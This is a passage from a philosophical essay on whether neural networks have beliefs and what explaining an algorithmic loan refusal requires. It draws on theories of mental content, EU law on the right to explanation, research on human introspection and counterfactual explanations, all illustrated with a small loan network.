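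If the mind uses several formats, some beliefs may not be sentence-like. The loan officer might know his way around town by an inner map. A map that shows the bank north of the river and the station north of the bank also shows the station north of the river, with no separate entry for that fact. So even a successful defence of the language of thought may support the second step of the argument from missing symbols only for some beliefs.

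### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

A network might also have parts that match our concepts only roughly. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished two levels of describing a cognitive system. The conceptual level uses concepts that people consciously think with when doing a task, such as the concept of coffee. The subconceptual level uses finer features, which correspond to the activations of individual units. He argued that only the subconceptual level can describe exactly how a network works, and that descriptions in terms of whole concepts are approximations.

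His example came from a debate in which Pylyshyn suggested how to find a network's representation of coffee. Take the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky gave a rough list of features, on which the subtraction would look like this:

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
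| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The remainder represents coffee only as it is in a cup. It includes the shape the cup gives the liquid and the liquid's contact with porcelain. Starting with a can of ground coffee would give a different remainder, perhaps brown powder, powder touching metal and a burnt smell. Smolensky concluded that the patterns for coffee in different contexts have a family resemblance. They are similar enough for the network to treat them in similar ways, but no single pattern is present every time the network represents coffee.

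The same subtraction works on the three-input loan network. For most applicants, adding a missed repayment lowers hidden unit A by 1 and raises B by 3. But for an applicant with neither a good income nor a steady job, A is already zero and can't go lower, so only B changes. Even this tiny network has two slightly different patterns for "missed a repayment", and which one appears depends on the rest of the application.

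Andy Clark's 1989 book *Microcognition* introduced the term "semantically transparent" for systems in which the concepts people use to describe the system's behaviour neatly match the items its inner processes operate on. The lender's list is semantically transparent because people describe its decisions in terms of missed repayments, and the program has a condition that means just that. Smolensky's coffee network is not, because people describe its behaviour in terms of coffee, but it works with features that change from one container to the next.

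Semantic transparency is different from transparency for a particular person and purpose. The list of a million lending rules is semantically transparent but too long to read, while the small loan network is not semantically transparent but is easy for an expert to explain. When a model's inner patterns match concepts poorly, disclosure is harder mainly because somebody has to work out which patterns correspond to which concepts, and how closely.

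### Information and use

Patterns that don't neatly match our concepts can still have content. Several philosophers have tried to explain how an inner state can be about something without being a sentence, and most of them appeal to what information the state carries and how the system uses it.

Fred Dretske started with ordinary cases of information, such as tree rings, which indicate a tree's age. A tree doesn't believe anything about its age, so carrying information is not enough for belief. In a 1988 book, Dretske added that the state must control behaviour because of what it indicates, and that it gets this role through learning. If a bird gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly, it may come to avoid monarchs. Learning has then given one of the bird's inner states control over this avoidance because that state indicates monarchs.

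It is harder to explain how such a state can be wrong. If the same state also occurs when the bird sees a harmless lookalike, perhaps it just indicates "monarch or lookalike" and is never mistaken. Ruth Millikan proposed that what a state means depends on what has to be true for the response to it to do its job. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for safety. Even if most slaps are false alarms, the signal still means danger, because diving helped earlier beavers only when danger was present.

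Nicholas Shea extended this approach to the states that cognitive scientists study. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he holds that a system can get its functions from learning with feedback as well as from evolution. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system carries out its functions. Smolensky similarly held that a network's states represent its surroundings accurately to the extent that the network meets its goals. He added that failures can't generally be traced to one state, because each state belongs to a large system that succeeds or fails as a whole.

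Jacqueline Harding turned ideas of this kind into testable conditions for language models. An inner pattern represents a property if it carries information about that property, the model uses this information to do its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The three-input loan network is small enough to check by hand.

- **Information:** B exceeds A by at least 2 for every applicant who has missed a repayment, and never exceeds A for anyone else.
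- **Use:** Suppose the lender always gives A and B the values they would have had without the missed repayment. The network then approves three kinds of applicant whom it should refuse.
- **Misrepresentation:** An applicant with a good income, a steady job and a clean record gives A a value of 5 and B a value of 3. If the lender changes these to 4 and 6, the network refuses her as if she had missed a repayment.

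So by these standards the network has a state that represents a missed repayment, although it has no inner sentence. That state is not a separate item, because both units also depend on income and job history. It may not amount to a belief, but the example shows that an inner state can have content and produce a decision without being sentence-like. Someone who explains belief in terms of information and use can therefore accept the first step of the argument from missing symbols and reject the second.

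On this account, making a network transparent means showing which inner states carry which information and how the network uses it. This requires examining the network's internals, and may also require knowing about its surroundings and training. Suppose a clerk has put another customer's missed repayment on the applicant's file. The resulting state could mean that she missed a repayment, which is false, or only that her file contains one, which is true. The activations are the same either way. To decide between them, Millikan would look at which of the two made the response useful in the past.

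### Beliefs that show in behaviour

The loan officer's colleagues find out what he believes about the applicant by listening to what he says and watching what he does, without examining his brain. According to interpretivism, this is more than a convenient substitute for looking inside, because having a belief consists in behaving in ways that are best explained by ascribing it.

Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict what a system will do from its physical make-up, from its design, or by taking what he called the intentional stance. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively this way has beliefs in the full sense.

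This affects which programs have beliefs worth mentioning. The points formula from earlier predicts every one of the three-input loan network's decisions, so saying that the network distrusts people who miss repayments adds nothing. Nobody can calculate AlphaGo's next move from its weights, but a strong player can often predict it by assuming that AlphaGo wants to win and has noticed a threat.

Dennett gave an example that bears directly on the second step of the argument from missing symbols. A programmer said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was true and helped people predict the program's play. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from how its other processes worked together. Someone who searched the program for that sentence would not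 find it, but would be wrong to conclude that the description was false.

Dennett accepted that a system whose behaviour is this predictable must have some internal way of producing it, and that scientists may well decide to call some of its states representations. But on his view they do this after finding that the intentional stance works, and they can establish that the system has beliefs without finding the representations first.

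Donald Davidson also explained belief through interpretation. He imagined an interpreter who has to work out what a stranger's words mean and what the stranger believes, both at once and with no dictionary. The interpreter can only begin by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true and fit together. For Davidson, what a fully informed interpreter could find out is all there is to know about somebody's beliefs. (David Lewis developed a related procedure, which has since become a starting point for attempts to translate networks' inner states into sentences.)

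Davidson's conditions for belief were much stricter than Dennett's. He thought only creatures who can interpret the speech of others have beliefs, which would exclude the loan network and AlphaGo. Chatbots use language, but he also argued that a machine's typed answers alone cannot show what its words mean, because an interpreter has to see how those words connect with things in the world. A follower of Davidson might therefore need to know much more about a chatbot than a transcript contains, but the missing facts are about how it interacts with people and things, not about sentences stored in its weights.

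Eric Schwitzgebel defends dispositionalism, the view that a belief is a cluster of tendencies. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to go there when she wants one, say yes if a guest asks, and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. She can hold the belief without having every tendency. Schwitzgebel used the example of a professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions to her students show that she expects less of some than of others. He thinks asking whether she really believes in equality is misguided, because she has only some of the tendencies, and that an accurate answer would describe which ones.

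The same may be true of a language model that answers a question correctly when asked directly but relies on the wrong answer when writing a plan. Schwitzgebel's account allows for a mixed answer about whether the model has the belief, while a search for an inner sentence would have to end in a yes or a no. His clusters include conscious feelings such as surprise, so it remains open whether a language model could have all the tendencies that go with a typical human belief.

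On these accounts, people could learn a system's beliefs by observing and testing it in a wide enough range of situations, and may not need to look inside it. These accounts also challenge the first step of the argument from missing symbols, because the belief that explains a decision may be a pattern in the system's behaviour rather than an inner state that caused the decision. In practice, though, nobody can test everything. If the 300 facts in the larger loan network are all yes-or-no, there are about 2 × 10^90 possible applicants, and the network might treat some rare combination of facts in a way that no test has revealed. An interpretivist can therefore have good reasons to look inside the system, to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

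### Doing without beliefs

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that there may be no such things as beliefs. He regarded our everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory of what causes behaviour, and a poor one, because it had barely changed since ancient Greece and explained little about sleep, mental illness or how people learn. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, then concluded that it didn't exist. Churchland expected neuroscience to show the same of beliefs. Patricia Churchland defended a similar view in her 1986 book *Neurophilosophy*.

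A common objection is that this position defeats itself, since anyone who argues for it presumably believes it. Paul Churchland compared this to a defense of vital spirit, the substance once supposed to make things alive. On that defense, a person who denies that vital spirit exists must have none, so he must be dead and his claim can be ignored. The argument assumes the theory in question, that life requires vital spirit, and the objection about belief makes the same mistake. But the comparison doesn't show that talk of beliefs is as bad a theory as phlogiston. People use it all the time to predict what others will do, often correctly.

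Fodor and Pylyshyn defined eliminativism as the view that psychology can do without the notion of representation. Paul Churchland's version was narrower: he rejected sentence-like attitudes but thought that brains represent the world with patterns of activity. Chalmers, in *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation*, described what such patterns can do that simple symbols can't. In a network that classifies animals, the patterns for cats and dogs are closer to each other than to the pattern for elephants. When the network is first given a hamster, it will probably produce a pattern close to the one for mice and treat the hamster accordingly. The symbols "cat", "dog" and "elephant" have no inner structure that could reflect these similarities.

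For an eliminativist, nothing counts as evidence that a network has a belief, so a request for the belief behind the refusal has no answer. The lender would have to explain the network in whatever terms best describe its workings, such as how it groups similar applicants, and the applicant might have to learn some of those terms first. The grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero suggest that this is sometimes possible, although few loan applicants would have the time. Eliminativism also gives no support to the argument from missing symbols. If there are no sentence-like beliefs in people, their absence from a network cannot be what makes the network less transparent than a person. (Ramsey, Stich and Garon later argued that certain networks, if they are good models of human memory, would support eliminativism.)

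### A giant lookup table

The accounts disagree most clearly about a machine that looks up its answers. Suppose the lender replaces the larger network with a table that has one row for each of the 2 × 10^90 possible applicants. Each row contains the network's decision for that applicant, so the table and the network always give the same decision. No such table could exist, because it would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the example lets us compare two systems that make the same decisions in different ways.

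The table has no language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded storing every pair of input and output as a trick, much like learning English from a phrase book. Half of the rows might contain the words "missed repayment: yes", but if the machine treats each row's address as a single unit, those words have no effect on what it does, just as the labels on a network's nodes have no effect on what the network does. Deleting or changing any row would not affect the others.

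An account based on information and use leads to a less definite conclusion. The row the machine selects carries information about the applicant, and the machine uses it to decide. But each row is about one complete combination of 300 facts. No single state represents a missed repayment and affects the decision in every row that includes one, so at most the table represents whole applicants.

The table is the hardest case for interpretivists because it behaves exactly like the network. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a similar machine that stored a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of a certain length. He thought it obvious that such a machine would have no intelligence, however well it talked, and concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. An interpretivist can reply that the behaviour to be explained includes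 learning. If the lender corrects one decision by training the network further, its decisions about similar applicants will probably change too, whereas correcting one row of the table changes only that row. But a bigger table, with rows for every possible history of corrections, would copy this behaviour as well, and a strict interpretivist would then have to credit it with whatever beliefs the network has.

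An eliminativist sees no puzzle here, because on that view neither system has beliefs. For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the table has beliefs. The lender can tell the applicant whether her missed repayment changed the outcome by comparing her row with the one that differs only in that repayment.

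## What a demand for reasons assumes about the decision-maker

An applicant who asks why the lender refused her might want the mechanism (how the network turned the facts about her into a decision), the factors (which of those facts counted and how much), or a justification (such as an argument that one missed repayment is reason enough to refuse somebody). Under the third step of the argument from missing symbols, the only acceptable answer is to disclose the contentful inner state that produced the refusal. European law gives applicants a right to an explanation, but it doesn't require that disclosure.

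### What European law asks for

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, someone who is subject to a significant decision made by a computer alone can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". This wording could mean a formula, a list of factors or something vaguer. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

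The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna had to decide what else the agency had to tell her, and it appointed an expert. He wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

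The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough. But the agency still had to explain the calculation, however complex it was. The customer had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that some of this was a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

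The GDPR mainly requires the factors behind a decision, along with an outline of the mechanism. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible but false account of the system. The explanation's main purpose is to let the customer argue against the decision, so it need not justify the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds another right. When an organisation makes a harmful decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, the person affected can ask it to explain how it used the system and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. The first part of the explanation would tell a loan applicant whether a clerk followed the network's recommendation automatically or made up his own mind. The second would give the factors behind the decision, and perhaps the clerk's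 justification if he had one. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the Article, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

It is less clear when anyone can use this right. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that provisions the amendments did not postpone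 began to apply on 2 August 2026. On that reading, Article 86 already applies, but the rules that define the high-risk systems it covers do not, so an applicant might be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

### Whether machines should explain more than people do

If the lender employed a loan officer instead of a network, nobody would ask to see the officer's neurons. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that many proposals for explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people without good reason. Their argument has roughly this form:

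1. When people justify a decision, they cite beliefs and aims, and say which considerations weighed most.
2. These reasons do not reveal the process in the brain that led to the decision, which is largely opaque even to the person deciding.
3. We accept such reasons as good enough from lenders, officials and judges.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on who or what makes it.
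5. Opaque algorithms can provide explanations of the same kind.
6. So we should ask algorithms for such explanations, and should not generally expect an account of their inner workings.

Zerilli and colleagues supported the second premise with evidence about professionals. Publicity about a case influences judges roughly as much as jurors, even though most judges try hard to be impartial. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent that supports it. Human credit checkers may rely heavily on a first impression, which favours well-dressed applicants.

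For the fifth premise, Zerilli and colleagues borrowed four styles of explanation that Reuben Binns and colleagues had drawn in 2018 from research on interpretable models and legal commentary on the GDPR. In the accompanying car insurance examples, an insurer could tell a driver how much each factor raised or lowered her predicted risk, what share of similar drivers got the cheapest price, or what happened to an earlier customer like her. It could also tell her what would have changed the result, for instance that she would have got the cheapest price if 10% or less of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explaining the effect of each factor and explaining what would have changed the result were closest to the reasons people give.

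They also considered some defences of a double standard. One was that a single algorithm can affect millions of people, but they replied that a supreme court can too. Another was that nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes, but they answered that punishment exists to correct bad motives, which algorithms lack. They did allow for stricter rules if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

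The Psychologist reported on research that similarly concluded that we "delude ourselves" when we think we understand how other people decide. The researchers warned against holding accurate algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate humans. The magazine pointed out that this warning assumes somebody has shown the algorithm to be more accurate.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A loan officer might say that he refused an applicant because she had recently failed to repay a debt and he wants the lender to get its money back. A statement that a network lowered her score by five points for the missed repayment contains no aim or belief. It describes an influence on the decision, which may be just what she needs, but it isn't the same kind of explanation as the officer's. If she wants to know the aim, she has to ask the lender why it uses a network that treats missed repayments this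 way.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defended a stricter standard for machines with two arguments. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the plane's nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims would be that the software believed the plane was going up and acted to correct this. That explanation leaves out the dependence on a single sensor, which is what an engineer would have to change.

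Günther and Kasirzadeh accepted that people's behaviour sometimes has to be explained by how the brain works. If a patient shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, it would be misleading to say that he wanted to insult anyone. But scientists often cannot explain human decisions this way, whereas engineers can often inspect an algorithm and change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argued that this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, so algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency unless there is a good reason against it. They added that the difference might also be justified because people have a right to privacy and machines do not.

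Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is that some networks cannot be explained in terms of beliefs at all. They imagined a network that detects dogs in pictures, whose 1,200 inputs each give the colour of one pixel. One of its inner features might be x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, and nobody knows what belief, if any, this corresponds to. Changing pixel 2 to blue might make the network detect a dog in one picture and make no difference in another, so saying that the network believes pixel 2 matters would not help anyone predict what it does. They concluded that engineers can explain such a network only by how it works.

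But an explanation of how the network works may be just as useless here. The formula for the dog feature already describes part of how the network works, and it doesn't help the reader understand it. The argument also applies less well to the loan network, because its inputs, such as missed repayments, mean something to the applicant even though its hidden units do not.

The argument from the plane crash is more convincing, although it concerns a different purpose. Investigators needed to understand the mechanism to find a fault and prevent it from recurring, whereas the applicant wants to know whether to contest a refusal. Zerilli and colleagues could accept that engineers need to understand the mechanism and still deny that the applicant does.

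### The doctor and the eyebrows

Søgaard, who attributed the opacity of networks to their size, also described a case in which the human decision-maker is opaque. Mary is a doctor who has seen many patients with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and all of them happened to have bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, also has bushy eyebrows and tells her that his breathing is shallow and infrequent at night. Mary diagnoses sleep apnoea, but Eric has noticed her looking at his eyebrows and complains to the National Board of Health that they influenced her diagnosis.

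Under the standard Zerilli and colleagues proposed, Mary has explained her diagnosis once she says that Eric's symptoms are typical of sleep apnoea. Her reason supports the diagnosis whether or not his eyebrows influenced her, so it doesn't help the board with Eric's complaint. Mary may be unaware of any influence, in which case she would sincerely give the same answer with or without it.

Suppose a hospital had trained a network on Mary's past patients, and the network had made the diagnosis. The hospital could run it again on the same case with the eyebrows changed. This means changing one entry if the network takes a list of facts, but if it takes a photograph, someone has to edit the eyebrows, and the network might react to signs of the editing instead. The hospital can repeat the test as often as it likes because the network starts with the same weights every time, whereas nobody can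 return Mary to the moment before she met Eric.

This supports Günther and Kasirzadeh's view that we should ask more of machines when machines can provide more. However, the hospital gets the extra information by rerunning the network, without having to understand any of its weights. Søgaard concluded that networks are in practice less opaque than people. Engineers could in principle print every step of a network's calculation and keep a record of its training, but Mary may have forgotten most of the patients who shaped her judgment.

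Researchers can run similar tests on people, but usually only on groups. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Those with typically white names got about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. This is strong evidence that names influenced employers, but it can't show whether a name was the reason for any particular rejection.

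### What people can report about their own reasons

Mary could plausibly be mistaken about herself. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, and picked the best. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

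Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for their reasons often infer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports this. Participants read a file on a job applicant, and the researchers varied details such as her grades, her looks and whether she had spilled coffee in an interview. They asked participants how much each detail had affected their opinion of her. Except for judgments of her intelligence, participants' reports had little relation to the real effects. Their reports closely matched the guesses of other people who had never seen the file.

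People will even give reasons for choices they didn't make. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they explained the swapped choices, some referred to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

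These findings leave open the possibility that people sometimes know their reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may not have been the direct cause of the choices in the stockings study. The shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right, and might have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. If so, asking them about position was the wrong question. Adam Morris and colleagues reported in 2025 that people choosing between options with several attributes could often say quite accurately how they weighed those attributes. A loan officer who deliberately compares income, job and repayments may well be better at reporting his reasons than a shopper choosing between identical stockings.

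Even an accurate report can leave out an important influence. In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Participants rated education as more important for the job when the male candidate was well educated than when he was not. They could truthfully say that they had judged him on his education, but his sex had affected how much education counted. The bias disappeared when participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex. This remedy changes the procedure and doesn't require anyone to know what influenced them.

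The evidence is a problem for the third step of the argument from missing symbols. If making a decision transparent means disclosing the inner state that produced it, many ordinary human decisions are not transparent, even when the people who made them are articulate. Defenders of this step can accept that both people and networks are opaque, but they can no longer use human reasons as an example of the transparency that networks lack.

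### Accountability without inner states

Some accounts of explanation avoid this problem because they don't expect anyone to disclose an inner state. The sociologist Elena Esposito starts from the fact that people explain themselves without access to one another's thoughts. For her, an explanation is a reformulation, in which the speaker offers new words, examples or connections until the listener can make sense of what happened. It therefore depends on the audience. The lender might tell the applicant about her missed repayment and show a regulator how often he refuses people with similar incomes. Esposito thinks that machines can also take part in such exchanges while their inner workings remain opaque. (A chatbot can already reformulate an answer endlessly, although its written reasoning may not match its computation.)

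She takes support from the law, where a judge's written reasons must be ones that the parties and other courts can examine, but need not retrace how the judge reached the verdict. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, made a related proposal for public agencies that use algorithms. It recommended keeping the existing standard for human explanations, so that the agency stays fully responsible for its decision and has to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

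A reformulation can satisfy its audience and still be false. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had given the customer's data equal weight was easy to understand, but the court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information she received did not match the facts. Someone therefore has to check the explanation against the system, even if the customer never sees the details.

The philosopher Juan Durán is concerned more with whether people are justified in trusting an algorithm's output than with explanations. His view, computational reliabilism, builds on the idea that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe that process. Durán and Nico Formanek first applied this to computer simulations in 2018. The version published in 2026 extends it to machine learning and holds that an output is justified if it comes from a reliable algorithm.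 On this view, the evidence for reliability includes formal checks, performance measures, the experts' competence and the research community's practices, none of which requires knowing what the hidden units stand for.

However, reliability is always relative to some group of cases. Suppose the lender has results for 10,000 past applicants, and the larger network was right about 9,600 of them, or 96%. Of the 10,000, 200 had recently become self-employed, and the network was right about only 120 of those, or 60%. A recently self-employed applicant has little reason to trust the network, despite its high overall accuracy. Better records can solve this problem for groups that somebody thinks to check. Even then, an applicant who accepts that the network is usually right may want to know whether it was wrong about her.

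In a counterfactual explanation, the lender tells a loan applicant the smallest change to the facts of her own case that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly with the GDPR in mind. The explanation is simple for the applicant with a good income, a steady job and a missed repayment, because removing the missed repayment is the only single change that would have got her the loan.

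A second applicant has a missed repayment and neither a good income nor a steady job. The three-input network gives the following results for every possible variation.

| What changes | Number of facts changed | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3 | refuse |
| Good income | 1 | −2 | refuse |
| Steady job | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| No missed repayment | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| Good income and steady job | 2 | 2 | refuse |
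| No missed repayment and good income | 2 | 3 | approve |
| No missed repayment and steady job | 2 | 4 | approve |
| All three | 3 | 7 | approve |

No single change is enough, but two pairs of changes would work. The lender could truthfully tell her about either pair, though they lead to different plans. The missed repayment will stop counting after a year. If she has just started her job, it will take two years to count as steady, so an explanation that mentions only the job might make her wait a year longer than necessary when she could have qualified sooner with a pay rise.

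Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that changing one fact in the data can require an action that changes others. If the applicant has been in her job for 18 months and moves to a better-paid one, her income rises but she starts the two years again. The explanation also describes the network only as it is now. If the lender retrains it next month, she could do everything he suggested and still be refused, unless he has promised to honour the explanation.

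The search remains practical for the larger network. With 300 yes-or-no facts, the lender needs 300 runs to test changing each fact alone and 44,850 more to test every pair, and he doesn't have to interpret any hidden units. The lender's list of rules would yield the same counterfactuals, because a counterfactual depends only on which inputs lead to which decisions. Counterfactuals therefore don't require symbolic inner states, and they can't show whether a system has any.

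### Whether an explanation states the actual grounds

In 2023, Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen objected to explaining opaque systems after the fact. Developers often do this by building a simpler model that imitates the original, then presenting how it works as the explanation. Babic and Cohen argued that such explanations don't give the actual grounds for a decision. They also doubted that people can use them to plan what to do next or to judge whether anyone deserves blame.

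Suppose that almost everyone with a good income in the lender's records also owns a home. A simpler model could match nearly all of the loan network's past decisions by using home ownership in place of income. Relying on that model, the lender would tell a refused applicant that she should have owned a home, even though the network never used home ownership. This explanation would be easy to understand, but it would probably fail the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure that the lender actually applied.

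Counterfactuals avoid this mistake if the lender finds them by rerunning the network itself. The network would in fact have approved the first applicant's loan without the missed repayment. Babic and Cohen's other doubts are still partly justified, as the second applicant's two possible plans show. A counterfactual also gives the applicant no attitude to resent, such as the contempt for people in debt that might lead a loan officer to refuse her. She can blame the lender for using the network, but to do that she needs to know what he knew about it and why he chose it.

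Babic and Cohen preferred models that people can understand directly, even where these are somewhat less accurate. Rudin had argued that in high-stakes decisions such models are often just as accurate. Babic and Cohen would be right to insist on a readable model for the three-input loan decision, because the list of four rules gives identical decisions and anyone can read it. Their advice is harder to apply where no readable model performs as well.

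Their objection does establish that an explanation should be true of the system that made the decision. That is a weaker claim than the third step of the argument from missing symbols, since a true account of what a network did might describe several influences working together and no sentence-like state. How much of the truth an explanation needs to include depends on its purpose. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) includes this dependence on purpose in its definition of transparency. For most of the purposes people have when they ask for reasons, an explanation does not need to include a symbolic inner state.

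| Purpose of the demand | What would satisfy it | Does it need symbolic inner states? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the facts were right | A copy of the data and a record of the run | No |
| Contest a decision | The factors that counted, and what would have changed the result | No |
| Get a different decision next time | Changes the applicant can make, and a promise to honour them | No |
| Find out whether a bias affected one case | Rerunning the case with only the suspect fact changed | No |
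| Find and repair a fault | An account of the part of the mechanism that failed | No, though parts with clear roles make the search easier |
| Decide whether to trust the system | Its record on similar cases, and evidence of how people built and maintain it | No |
| Judge whether the policy is fair | A justification from the people who chose to use the system | No |
| Learn which belief caused the decision | Evidence that a particular inner state had that content and produced the decision | Only if beliefs have to be inner sentences |

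## Whether separate inner states lie behind a network's behaviour

The fourth step of the argument from missing symbols is that learned networks contain no separate, sentence-like states. Inspecting the weights rarely settles this, but researchers can test its consequences. If a network's beliefs were separate items that caused its behaviour, researchers should be able to add or remove one without disturbing the rest, and to identify which of them produced a particular answer.

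### Propositional modularity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made the best-known argument that some networks fail both tests, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They started from everyday talk about beliefs, which they thought commits people to a view they called propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are also semantically interpretable, meaning each is about something and has its effects because of what it is about. Finally, beliefs cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

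The causal requirement is strict. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that, in the common-sense view, the question of which belief Clouseau used still has an answer. He held both, but one may have produced the inference while the other played no part.

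The lender's list of rules works this way. He can delete line 1 without changing the others, and for any refused applicant he can say which line applied.

### Sixteen sentences and one more

To show a system that doesn't behave this way, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to sort sentences into true and false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, with the first eight standing for the animal and the last eight for the property. Ten of the 16 training sentences were true and six were false.

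| Sentence | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | false |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 00111111 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 11001000 | true |

Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave correct answers for two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", so it had learned something more general than a list of 16 answers.

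Everything the network had learned was in 68 weights and five biases, which are numbers added to a unit's total regardless of the input. Any answer depended on many of these numbers, and each number contributed to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur, and that it made no sense to ask whether that belief had played a role in a particular answer.

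They then trained Network B on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, the two networks would differ by one item. Instead, they differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the added sentence. Training on a few more or fewer sentences would give another set of numbers. All these networks would classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing else that the networks had in common. In their view, networks that "believe that dogs have fur" would therefore not form a natural kind, whereas everyday psychology treats people with that belief as one.

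They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, and if Network A describes thinking itself rather than the hardware underneath it, then there are no beliefs, much as there is no phlogiston. They did not claim that human memory does work this way. The fourth step of the argument from missing symbols relies only on their claims about the network.

However, the comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Two networks trained on the same sentences from different random starting weights would usually also differ almost everywhere, so comparing separately trained networks can't show which differences the seventeenth sentence caused.

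### Beliefs at a coarser level

Comparing networks number by number can also exaggerate how different they are. In the three-input loan network, suppose the lender multiplies all the weights into hidden unit A by ten and divides the weight from A to the output by ten. He also doubles the weights into B and halves the weight from B to the output. All eight weights are now different. For the applicant with a good income, a steady job and a missed repayment, A rises from 4 to 40 and B from 6 to 12, but the output is (0.2 × 40) − (0.5 × 12) = 2, as before. The outputs for the other seven applicants don't change either. Only a description that ignores the scale of each unit shows what the two networks share.

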